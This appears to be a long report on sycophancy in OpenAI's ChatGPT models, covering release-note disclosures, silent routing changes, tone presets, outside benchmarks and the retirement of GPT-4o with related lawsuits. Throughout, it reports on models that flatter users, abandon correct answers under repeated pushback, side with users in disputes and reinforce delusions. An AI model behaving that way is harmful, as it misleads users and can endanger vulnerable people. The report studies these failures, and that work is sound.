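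The GPT-5.1 system card showed that the Instant model had got worse on emotional reliance. OpenAI could have told users this in one sentence of the November 2025 release note, which instead described answers as becoming "both smarter and more conversational".

The note of 5 May 2026 has a similar gap. OpenAI told Plus and Pro users that GPT-5.5 Instant would make better use of their past chats, files and Gmail, but the note doesn't mention OpenAI's finding a year earlier that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) did point out that the changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT.

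Seven weeks later, OpenAI wrote that the model should adapt better when users "push back on an answer". Adapting is an improvement if the user has spotted a mistake, but giving in to a user who is wrong is a classic form of sycophancy. OpenAI did not say how it had stopped the model from learning to do that too.

OpenAI even left out of its release note an improvement that would have interested anyone worried about flattery. In *改进 ChatGPT 中的 GPT‑5.6 Sol,并扩大免费用户的使用权限* (2026), the Chinese version of its August 2026 announcement, OpenAI wrote that the updated Sol offers helpful corrections when agreeing would do no good. The release note, published the same day, mentions reliable facts, focused answers and a new slider, but not these corrections.

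### Late and missing announcements

A count of announcements leaves out changes that OpenAI never announced, and two later admissions show that there were some. The version of o4-mini that OpenAI withdrew on 6 June 2025 had no entry in either log when it came out. Users learned of it only from the withdrawal notice, in which OpenAI said it had meant to improve the length of the model's responses.

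The other case involved GPT-5.2 Thinking, which lets users choose how long the model reasons. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the reasoning time for the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also shortened Extended, the setting for people who want more reasoning. OpenAI disclosed both changes on 4 February, when it restored Extended. For 25 days, customers who chose Extended had got less reasoning than before without being told. The eventual note was good because it gave dates and admitted the error.

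The logs are also incomplete. The main log has 14 of the changes in the table between August 2025 and August 2026, but seven of those are missing from the Model Release Notes, including the warmer GPT-5 and the launch of GPT-5.1. Copies of the same log can differ too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس*, a machine-translated Urdu copy, has an entry for GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 that was absent from the English log in October. Saving dated copies of both logs would give a more reliable history of ChatGPT.

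### A warmer GPT-5

GPT-5 became the default on 7 August 2025, and users complained that it was too reserved and professional. Eight days later OpenAI made it warmer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company's promise of "small, genuine touches" and its statement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The outlet was already reporting a backlash.

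OpenAI's release note was unusually informative. It explained why the company had made the change, gave examples of the new phrases and, unlike any other note in the sample, discussed the risk of sycophancy. It also identified the tests as the ones in the GPT-5 system card. But it didn't include the new score. Readers could have checked the claim by comparing that score with the old one, which OpenAI had published only the week before.

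"No increase" could also mean several things, including no statistically significant increase. Suppose the fast model's old score of 0.052 meant 5.2 per cent of answers were sycophantic, and OpenAI tested 1,000 answers from each version. A rise to 7 per cent, or about a third, would still have been within the margin of error, so OpenAI could have reported it as no significant change.

The note also defines sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", which is narrower than the description in OpenAI's May post, which went well beyond flattery. A calm, sincere-sounding endorsement of a terrible plan hardly fits the August definition, though the tests may have been broader.

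### Messages sent to another model

In September 2025 users found that ChatGPT was answering some sensitive messages with a different model from the one they had selected. Neither log has a September entry about this. OpenAI explained it in the notes on 3 October, in an entry about an update to GPT-5 Instant. The company had been using its router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. OpenAI said it had shared this in a recent blog post, but the entry does not include when the routing began.

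OpenAI then switched these messages to GPT-5 Instant for users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or any model without reasoning. It said GPT-5 Instant now handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and replied faster. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore still get an answer from GPT-5 Instant when they were upset.

The routing is easy to defend. Someone in a crisis needs a safe answer more than their favourite model, and the August version of GPT-5's fast model had done badly on OpenAI's tests of such conversations. The weak point was disclosure. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell people which model was active "when asked", which helps only those who already suspect a switch. A small label on each rerouted answer would have made the switch visible to everyone.

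The dispute also exposed a gap in OpenAI's May promise to announce updates to "the models in ChatGPT". A router can change the answers people get without any change to the models. The looser pledge in the same post, about changes to how people interact with ChatGPT, fits this case better.

OpenAI was clearer a year later. On 14 September 2026, it told Plus and Pro users that it was ending automatic switching from the Instant model to the Thinking model. It added that ChatGPT could still switch models "for safety purposes".

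### The tone of GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI gave its frankest account of a change in tone in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March. The company admitted that the previous model could sound "cringe", being overbearing or making unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, and said the new one would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." OpenAI wrote that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks", and that the update directly reflected user feedback.

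This is much the same lesson that OpenAI drew from April 2025, when GPT-4o did well in tests despite being sycophantic. It also means that readers have little evidence for judging changes in tone. OpenAI gave figures for accuracy, including a 26.8 per cent fall in hallucinations on high-stakes questions when the model used the web, but it gave only pairs of sample answers for tone.

One pair of answers is to a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model began by assuring the user that they were not broken, which OpenAI called unnecessary and unhelpful. The new model began with the same reassurance in the third person, saying that many people struggle there, "including smart, attractive, socially capable people", usually through no fault of their own. It later added that dating in the city is harder for "high-quality people" and that the user might not be the problem.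 The new model may have had information about the user from earlier chats, since it mentioned their upcoming move to New York. Still, its answer is quite flattering for one that OpenAI chose as an example of a better tone.

Another sample in the launch post, about baseball, ends with an offer to explain why the off-season had felt quiet, "which is actually an interesting signal about MLB's next phase". OpenAI did not list this habit as a limitation in the post. Thirteen days later, it updated the model to reduce what it called teaser-style phrasing, such as "If you want…". The company may not have seen the habit as a fault until users objected.

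The post does have a limitations section, where OpenAI warns that answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean can sound stilted and says it is still working on tone. The release note repeats the post's opening paragraphs almost word for word but omits this section. Neither includes the model's lower self-harm scores, so users had to look in the system card for those.

### Personalities and tone controls

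After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to let users choose from several default personalities. It delivered the first four with GPT-5 in August 2025. Cynic was sarcastic, Robot precise and emotionless, Listener warm and calm, and Nerd playful and curious. In November it expanded the range to eight styles, including the default:

- Default
- Friendly
- Efficient
- Professional
- Candid
- Quirky
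- Cynical
- Nerdy

In December 2025, OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, partly to simplify the options.

OpenAI had also promised to let users influence a conversation through real-time feedback. The closest features in the release notes let people interrupt a long task to add information, or adjust the model's plan while it works. These help with research or a spreadsheet, but they are not designed for telling ChatGPT that it is being too agreeable.

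The presets do ease one problem, which is that any change to a single personality shared by hundreds of millions of people will annoy some of them. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users had openly rebelled when the personality changed. If people who want warmth can select it, OpenAI has less reason to impose it on everyone else.

But OpenAI kept changing the default. On the day it expanded the presets, it introduced GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer by default". In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and 19 days later it made the model more measured. Many people probably never open the personalisation menu, so these changes still matter more than the presets.

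The risk with users who do use the menu is that those most drawn to flattery will choose the warmest settings. OpenAI has admitted that it finds warmth and sycophancy hard to separate in training, so a warmer setting may well make the model agree with users somewhat more.

The Model Spec sets some limits on this. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance. The section has the Spec's highest level of authority, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. A user who asks for a warmer ChatGPT should therefore not get one that encourages them to drop their friends. Testing is needed to show whether the model follows the section at every setting.

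If each of the four controls has three positions, the eight styles of December 2025 allowed 8 × 3⁴ = 648 combinations, not counting users' own instructions. Rather than test them all, OpenAI could run the sycophancy test it already had for GPT-5 on the default and on Friendly at maximum warmth and enthusiasm, then publish both scores. Users would then know whether a friendlier ChatGPT was also less honest. None of the controls lets users ask directly for more disagreement, although they can do so in their custom instructions.

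## What outside tests found about later models

Researchers outside OpenAI have mostly found less sycophancy in its newer models than in older ones. Blind raters noticed it less often in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra failed a demanding new test about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models now encourage delusions far less than GPT-4o did, but flattery has fallen less, and a persistent user can still persuade a recent model to drop a correct claim. GPT-6 Astra is the newest OpenAI model in these studies, so they don't show how GPT-6.2 behaves.

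### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from several companies through 390 conversations designed to draw out sycophancy. In each, an AI program played a user and sent five messages, adapting them to the model's replies. The researchers illustrate their rules with the example of a team lead who is angry about a missed deadline, thinks a colleague caused the delay on purpose and wants help with a complaint. The model may describe the delay and its effects, but it should not call the delay deliberate just because the user insists. If the user then produces a message in which the colleague admits it, the model should revise its answer.

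Another AI model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored each conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4 (sycophancy that is central to a reply or recurs).

| Score | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pass) | 180 | 283 |
| 2 (mild failure) | 129 | 87 |
| 3 | 31 | 8 |
| 4 (worst) | 50 | 12 |
| Failure rate | 53.8% | 27.4% |

Mild failures fell by a third, but failures in the two worst grades fell by three quarters, from 81 conversations to 20. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, since repeating the test with three of the models changed their failure rates by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Sol gave in to pressure without new evidence in 178 conversations, more than any other model. Only xAI's Grok 4.6, at 26.2 per cent, had a lower overall failure rate than Astra.

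These rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had failed. The result for Sol may not apply to the version in ChatGPT, which OpenAI updated in August 2026 to offer more corrections. The AI judge seems reasonably good. On one set of conversations, it agreed with a panel of three people more closely than people agreed with one another, though it did less well on a second set.

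Pulipaka and colleagues also used 110 other conversations to test for cold replies, in which a model ignored or dismissed feelings that users had described. Under the standard instructions, each OpenAI model gave only one. When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy failures fell to 7.2 per cent for Sol and 3.1 per cent for Astra, but cold replies rose to 25.5 and 15.5 per cent. A ChatGPT user who adds a similar line to their custom instructions may well get replies that are less sycophantic but colder.

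In a third set of instructions, the researchers asked Astra for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. This cut its sycophancy failures to 8.2 per cent and produced no cold replies. These instructions might work less well elsewhere, because the researchers had tuned them to their own test. Still, the result suggests that OpenAI could make Astra considerably less sycophantic without making it unfriendly.

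### Giving way on facts

Dropping a correct answer because the user objects is the easiest form of sycophancy to define. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested for this in GPT-5.6 Terra (a sibling of Sol) and three commercial rivals. They began 100 conversations with a question that contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights weigh the cars waiting at them, and another 100 with a question based on a stereotype. An AI program played a user who believed the assumption. It could never concede and had to find a new argument each time. A model failed only if it stated the false claim as true, so partial concessions did not count as failures.

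| GPT-5.6 Terra had given way by | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False assumption | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% |
| Stereotype | 0% | 10% | 12% | 18% | 20% |

Terra got only two of the factual questions wrong at the start. It later gave way in 40 of the 75 conversations in which it still held the correct position after five turns. This was the best result among the four commercial models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave way on 97 per cent of the false assumptions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

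Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, so the turn 5 figures are closer to normal use, but a failure rate of one in four is still poor. The study included no older OpenAI model, so it cannot show whether Terra was an improvement.

Tests with short questions can give almost the opposite impression. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-nano, a very small model, on three types of short sycophancy question, using two prompting methods for each. The model's sycophancy rate was 0 per cent in five of the six combinations and 6.7 per cent in the other, which used questions with a false premise. The researchers concluded that the test had become too easy for recent models to show any differences.

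The number of turns does not explain everything. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-Mini with questions about images. The model adopted the user's wrong answer about 44 per cent of the time, whether the conversation had one turn or several. The rate was about 60 per cent for pathology images but about 20 per cent on a test of stereotypes. Terra also accepted stereotypes much less often than factual errors. One plausible reason is that companies train their models hard against prejudice, while a model whose reading of a tissue sample is uncertain has little basis for favouring it over the user's.

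### Taking the user's side

People who ask ChatGPT about a quarrel usually give only their own side. Myra Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark called ELEPHANT to test how models respond, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. In November 2026, Klem and Peters used it in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* to test ChatGPT-5.3 and three rivals. They tested each model through its ordinary website and through its API, which lets developers send messages to the model from their own programs.

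They used 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and had GPT-4o check the models' answers for three problems: validating the user, softening criticism and accepting the user's version of events. In a separate test, the researchers presented 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each side. This test needed no AI judge because verdicts that put both people in the right contradict each other. But the models had to give only a verdict, which ChatGPT rarely does in normal use.

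ChatGPT-5.3 wrote 12,000 of the 57,000 answers. The four models were generally more sycophantic on their websites than through their APIs, with an odds ratio of up to 7.56. At that ratio, a model that validated users 30 per cent of the time through its API would do so about 76 per cent of the time on its website. But DeepSeek's model sided with both people in a conflict more often through its API (82.3 per cent of conflicts) than on its website (43 per cent).

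Klem and Peters tested only one OpenAI model, so they could not show whether OpenAI has improved. They cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI models affirmed users' actions roughly 50 per cent more often than people did. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), AI systems validated users more than people did even when the users' behaviour was unsafe or unethical. Cheng and colleagues also found that people who had talked to a chatbot designed to be sycophantic were less willing to repair a conflict than those whose chatbot had challenged them.

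Models still seem to do worst on personal matters. On average, the eight models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested failed 57 per cent of the scenarios about family and friends, compared with 30 per cent of those about science and technology. Scientific claims are usually easier to check than accounts of what a relative meant by a remark.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied a milder form of sycophancy, in which a chatbot gives people mostly arguments for what they already want to do. They sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no sign that models were becoming more sycophantic over time. In their main experiment, with 1,500 people, the chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the conversations moved people away from that leaning on average, probably because the chatbot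 also raised useful points they had not considered. But the tasks included dividing money and forecasting the stock market, and people may respond differently when they are angry or in love.

### Praise

After users complained about the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, Surge AI ran the largest blind comparison of the two models. It paid 490 people to take part in 850 conversations, which included life advice, venting and casual chat. Each person wrote a prompt and rated an answer from each model without knowing which was which. The raters reported sycophancy in 9 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and 2 per cent for GPT-5.

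Overall, 48 per cent preferred GPT-4o, 43 per cent preferred GPT-5 and 9 per cent were undecided. The gap is too small to support Surge's claim of a clear preference for GPT-4o. With 850 conversations, two equally popular models would differ by at least this much about one time in eight. It is safer to conclude that people liked the two models about equally, even though they found GPT-4o more sycophantic.

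Surge sells human evaluations and training data to AI companies, so it gains if they believe that human raters catch what automated tests miss. It funded the study itself and did not work with any AI company on it. A greater weakness is that raters reported sycophancy only when they saw it as a problem. One objected when GPT-4o called them brave for just thinking about doing something, but a rater who enjoyed the compliment might not have reported it.

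Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, avoided this difficulty by having research assistants look for overt praise or sycophancy in every reply. They ran 56 conversations with the same two models, 14 per model on ChatGPT's website and 14 per model through the API. An AI program played the user in each 20-turn conversation. On the website, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 sycophantic remarks per reply and GPT-5 averaged 0.78, a fall of 53 per cent. GPT-5 was still more likely to flatter users than to push back.

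The sample is small, and the two people who graded each conversation agreed only moderately. But the study is a valuable check on the others because it is one of very few that used ChatGPT itself and human judges.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, including for sycophancy. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often. The companies did not include GPT-5, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* notes, so the tests cannot show whether models released after the rollback were better.

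None of these comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5 directly tests for lavish praise of bad ideas, the behavior that made the April 2025 update notorious. The closest recent evidence comes from one of the rules in FIGS, that praise and blame must match the facts. The eight models broke this rule in 16 per cent of conversations on average.

### Feeding delusions

OpenAI's models have improved most in how they respond to delusions. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chats from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly with GPT-4o, and had newer and older models write the next reply after each user message. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply, for example, endorsed a delusion, declared love for the user or attributed grand significance to the user's ideas.

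The table compares these results with those of the other studies that tested two OpenAI models in the same way.

| Study | What it measured | Older model | Newer model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Delusional behaviour | GPT-4o: 50.3% | GPT-5.4: 15.6% | 69% |
| Moore and colleagues | Romantic and similar behaviour | GPT-4o: 36.0% | GPT-5.4: 11.1% | 69% |
| Moore and colleagues | Sycophancy | GPT-4o: 35.5% | GPT-5.4: about 21% | About 41% |
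| Kirgis and colleagues | Sycophancy score per reply on ChatGPT's website | GPT-4o: 1.66 | GPT-5: 0.78 | 53% |
| Surge AI | Sycophancy that raters saw as a problem | GPT-4o: 9% | GPT-5: 2% | 78% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Sycophancy under pressure | GPT-5.6 Sol: 53.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 27.4% | 49% |

Moore and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released before GPT-4o. It scored 32.3 per cent on delusional behaviour and about 21 per cent on sycophancy. GPT-5.4 does much better than both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on delusional behaviour, but it has only returned to roughly GPT-4 Turbo's level on sycophancy.

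The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because the researchers chose conversations in which the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had behaved badly. GPT-4o's own results show the effect of this choice. Of the original replies, 86.2 per cent were delusional, compared with 50.3 per cent when GPT-4o answered the same messages again. The judge was also only 77.9 per cent accurate against human labels in earlier work. OpenAI helped to fund the study through a grant programme.

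A related study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), examined about 391,000 messages from 19 users. GPT-4o was used in 81 per cent of the chats and GPT-5 in 11.8 per cent. The researchers found sycophancy and delusions in GPT-5's messages too, but had too little data to say whether GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o.

The audit of ChatGPT's website supports the finding that reinforcement of delusions fell more than praise. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a later version of the paper by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5 reinforced delusions about a third as strongly as GPT-4o and escalated the drama about a sixth as strongly. GPT-5 also suggested outside help more often as a conversation went on, while GPT-4o did so most often near the beginning. But when users explored grand intellectual theories, with no obvious sign of illness or conspiracy, GPT-5 behaved much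 more like GPT-4o. These conversations may be harder for a model to handle because an odd theory can be a delusion, a hobby or occasionally a good idea.

The audit took its scenarios from Spiral-Bench, a test by the AI researcher Sam Paech. In the test's 30 conversations of 20 turns each, the model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who is easily drawn into strange ideas. In August 2025, GPT-5 and o3 both scored over 86 points, while one DeepSeek model scored 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. GPT-5 also judged the conversations, so the scores may be biased towards its own way of answering.

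Such results depend heavily on the simulated user. Claude 4 Sonnet scored poorly on Spiral-Bench but did well in *AI Induced Psychosis*, a separate test with different invented users. A company could therefore make its model handle Paech's seeker well without making it safe for other kinds of users.

### Why outside results differ from OpenAI's

OpenAI reported that sycophancy fell by 64 to 75 per cent between GPT-4o and GPT-5's fast model. The outside studies of those two models also found falls, of 53 and 78 per cent. Each study defined sycophancy differently, so there is little reason to expect the figures to match more closely.

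One reason for disagreement is that researchers usually test the API, while the public uses ChatGPT. The website can add its own instructions, safety filters and memory, and can send a message to another model. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96 per cent of which relied mainly on APIs. Researchers cannot simply adjust for the difference, because its direction varies by model. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, but GPT-5 was slightly worse on the website.

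GPT-4o also referred users to help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. OpenAI's router may explain part of this difference. The router was already redirecting some sensitive messages from GPT-4o to newer models in early October 2025, when the researchers ran their API tests. If they tested the website at about the same time, GPT-5 may have written some of the replies they counted as GPT-4o's.

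The date of a test also matters. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results for GPT-5's chat model with Paech's August results for the same API model on the same 14 scenarios. In August the model had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and in October the proportions were reversed. This looks like the effect of OpenAI's 3 October update, which was meant to help people in distress. That would be outside evidence that the update worked. The change also means that a study of "GPT-5" can be out of date within weeks. The poor August result also suggests that the GPT-5 that scored over 86 points on Spiral-Bench was a different model, probably the one that reasons before answering.

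None of the controlled tests of ChatGPT's website covered memory. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, and Klem and Peters started a new conversation for each prompt. Both choices make the results easier to compare, but ChatGPT increasingly draws on past conversations. Sycophancy may be harder to prevent when the model can draw on months of conversations about a user's genius than when it has no history with that user.

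Short tests also miss a lot. In FIGS, the judge's clearest example of sycophancy came after the first reply in 94 per cent of failed conversations. The user's behaviour in those extra turns seems to matter more than the number of turns. When Moore and colleagues added earlier messages to the real chats, delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points per 100 messages, but sycophancy did not clearly change. The rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent with 350 extra messages. The simulated users in FIGS and SPINE, by contrast, pushed for agreement throughout.

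The choice of AI judge can change a result about as much as a new model can. Pulipaka and colleagues had two AI models grade the same GPT-5.6 Luna answers to 400 questions from SycEval, an older benchmark that counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. GPT-4o classified 93 cases as sycophantic and Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 40. Gemini's count was 57 per cent lower, a difference almost as large as the 64 per cent fall in OpenAI's offline score for GPT-5.

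Even the lower count was too high. The researchers read 20 of the 40 cases and found that Luna had rightly corrected a mistake in nine and kept to a correct answer in the other 11. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the same benchmark, cites the broader complaint that researchers typically use automated judges without checking whether the judges' assessments of sycophancy match people's.

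A judge's scores also depend on the definition of sycophancy it is given. ELEPHANT can count sympathy for a user's feelings as sycophancy, while FIGS treats a lack of sympathy as a separate fault. SycEval ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models, and ELEPHANT ranked it the least. The most useful comparisons are therefore between models that answered the same questions and were scored by the same judge.

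Outsiders could now make such comparisons for each ChatGPT update. Klem and Peters have published the program they used to operate the chatbots' websites, and Pulipaka and colleagues have published their scenarios, simulated user and judge. One run of the 390 sycophancy conversations would take 1,950 messages to ChatGPT. A second run with memory on would test the feature that the existing studies leave out.

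## Withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first removed the model on 7 August 2025, but complaints persuaded the company to restore it for paying customers about a day later. It removed the model for good on 13 February 2026. In the six months between, OpenAI kept selling a model that had done much worse than its successor on the company's own sycophancy test and that Sam Altman said was harming some users. OpenAI officially attributed the retirement to low usage, but people with knowledge of the decision told the Wall Street Journal that safety was also a factor. Bereaved families and former users are suing OpenAI, and their claims were still allegations in December 2026.

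### Removal and return

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without warning, although developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Willison relayed the concern that the sudden removal could be hard on people who relied on the model for advice about their lives. He wondered whether OpenAI might keep it available for longer, and soon added an update saying it had. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would track how many people used the model to decide when to retire it.

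OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Altman took questions on a livestream in late October, and those about GPT-4o far outnumbered the others. He called it "a model that some users really love" and said it was also causing some users harm that they did not want. He promised that paying adults would keep access, at least for now.

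OpenAI kept that assurance for about three and a half months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It said it had restored GPT-4o partly to give some subscribers time to move their work to another model, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth and creative support those users had wanted. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement does not mention sycophancy, delusions or the lawsuits.

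### How many people still used it

OpenAI did not say which group of users it meant when it put GPT-4o's share at 0.1 per cent. Quiroz-Gutierrez assumed that 100 million people used ChatGPT each day, which gives 100,000 GPT-4o users. If OpenAI meant the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week, the figure is about 800,000. The Journal wrote that the number could be in the hundreds of thousands.

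The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. The model was available only to those paying at least $20 a month, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. OpenAI had imposed both restrictions, so low usage partly reflected its own decisions. If one user in 20 was paying (an invented figure), then 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those with access, which is still a small minority. A daily count also misses people who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week.

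### How much notice people got

After the August reversal, Altman assured users that they would get ample notice of any future retirement, Nairametrics (2026) reports. ChatGPT subscribers then got 15 days. OpenAI treated other customers better:

| Who lost access | OpenAI's notice | Access ended | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, first removal | None | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| ChatGPT subscribers, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
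| Organisations with custom versions of ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 or later | 3 April 2026 | 64 at most |
| Developers using the version from ChatGPT | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| Developers using the 2024 versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

Individual subscribers were the group most likely to have grown attached to the model, but they had the least time to prepare. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, the organisations in the third row, could keep using GPT-4o inside their custom GPTs for another seven weeks, according to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

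The two rows for developers cover the API, where the changes to GPT-4o are often misunderstood. OpenAI wrote in January that nothing was changing there "at this time", but it had already told developers in November that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that tracked the GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It removed that version on 17 February, four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The versions that stayed dated from August and November 2024, before the updates that Altman called too sycophantic. After the removal, some users who were trying to rebuild their companion at home through the API had only these older versions to work with.

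OpenAI has now scheduled the end of those too. As of November 2026, its list of API retirements gave a shutdown date of 14 January 2027. On the same page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3 but only three for GPT-4o, and the page gives no reason. A concern about GPT-4o's behaviour is unlikely to explain the shorter notice, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini have the same dates.

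If OpenAI had announced the February date when it restored GPT-4o in August, subscribers would have had six months to prepare, and the model would still have been withdrawn on the same day. Longer notice can be harmful when it extends access, because another five months with a model that reinforces someone's delusions could do more damage than a sudden end. But OpenAI did not make that argument in January, and it had already kept GPT-4o available for half a year.

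### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. More than 20,000 people signed over half a dozen petitions, including one for "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". Petitions are a rough measure of support, since one person can sign several and signers need not have used the model. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the movement accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust" and of failing to give the "plenty of notice" it had promised. Many users also resented losing the model the day before Valentine's Day.

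Some of the campaigners, but not all, were in love with a chatbot. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) quotes a member of a companion forum who was grieving because their companions were "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English reactions to the August switch, a Japanese user wrote that they had cried all morning. Other people in the same study complained about weaker reasoning or uneven performance.

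*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found three kinds of complaint. Some people were attached to GPT-4o. Others had spent months learning its quirks and building their work around it, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Paying customers also objected to losing the right to choose. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Syracuse University researcher who found clear emotional attachment in around 27 per cent of #keep4o posts. The share of campaigners who were attached may be higher, because people don't always express attachment publicly.

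The largest of the studies, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,400 posts by theme. Personal experiences with GPT-4o and views of how OpenAI had behaved each made up 15 per cent, calls to action 11 per cent, and arguments about users' rights and AI governance 10 per cent. A separate theme covered the handling of the transition, including notice periods and the readiness of replacements. A good part of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI withdrew the model, and OpenAI could have handled the withdrawal differently without keeping GPT-4o for ever.

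Campaigners often said that newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT generations, reports that they had not. It describes the protest as a possible grief reaction rather than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. That explanation fits some campaigners much better than others. A novelist whose prompts no longer work, for example, has a practical complaint however clinicians rate the new model's empathy.

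None of these studies measured how many people the retirement harmed, but there are credible reasons to worry. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide in April 2025, and he cried when he heard OpenAI would retire it. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve for the model as they would for a friend. She also thought a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated people practise their social skills.

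*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how people cope when an AI companion changes or disappears, suggests that OpenAI's August reversal may have made the final loss harder. People who thought the change was reversible tended to get stuck trying to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves found more closure. OpenAI had shown GPT-4o's users that enough protest could bring the model back, and then kept it available without an end date, so users had good reason to believe that a second campaign might work.

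### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

On 3 February 2026, ten days before the retirement, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to bring a group of California lawsuits together before one judge. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists 12. The Journal counted 13, probably because lawyers had submitted one more that Murphy declined to include. OpenAI supported this, but two plaintiffs opposed it.

The plaintiffs' lawyers had described eight of the cases in detail. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The post warns that the lawyers' filing is a partisan account. Another of the 12 cases is on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. The suit claims that ChatGPT had convinced him he was a warrior with a divine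 purpose.

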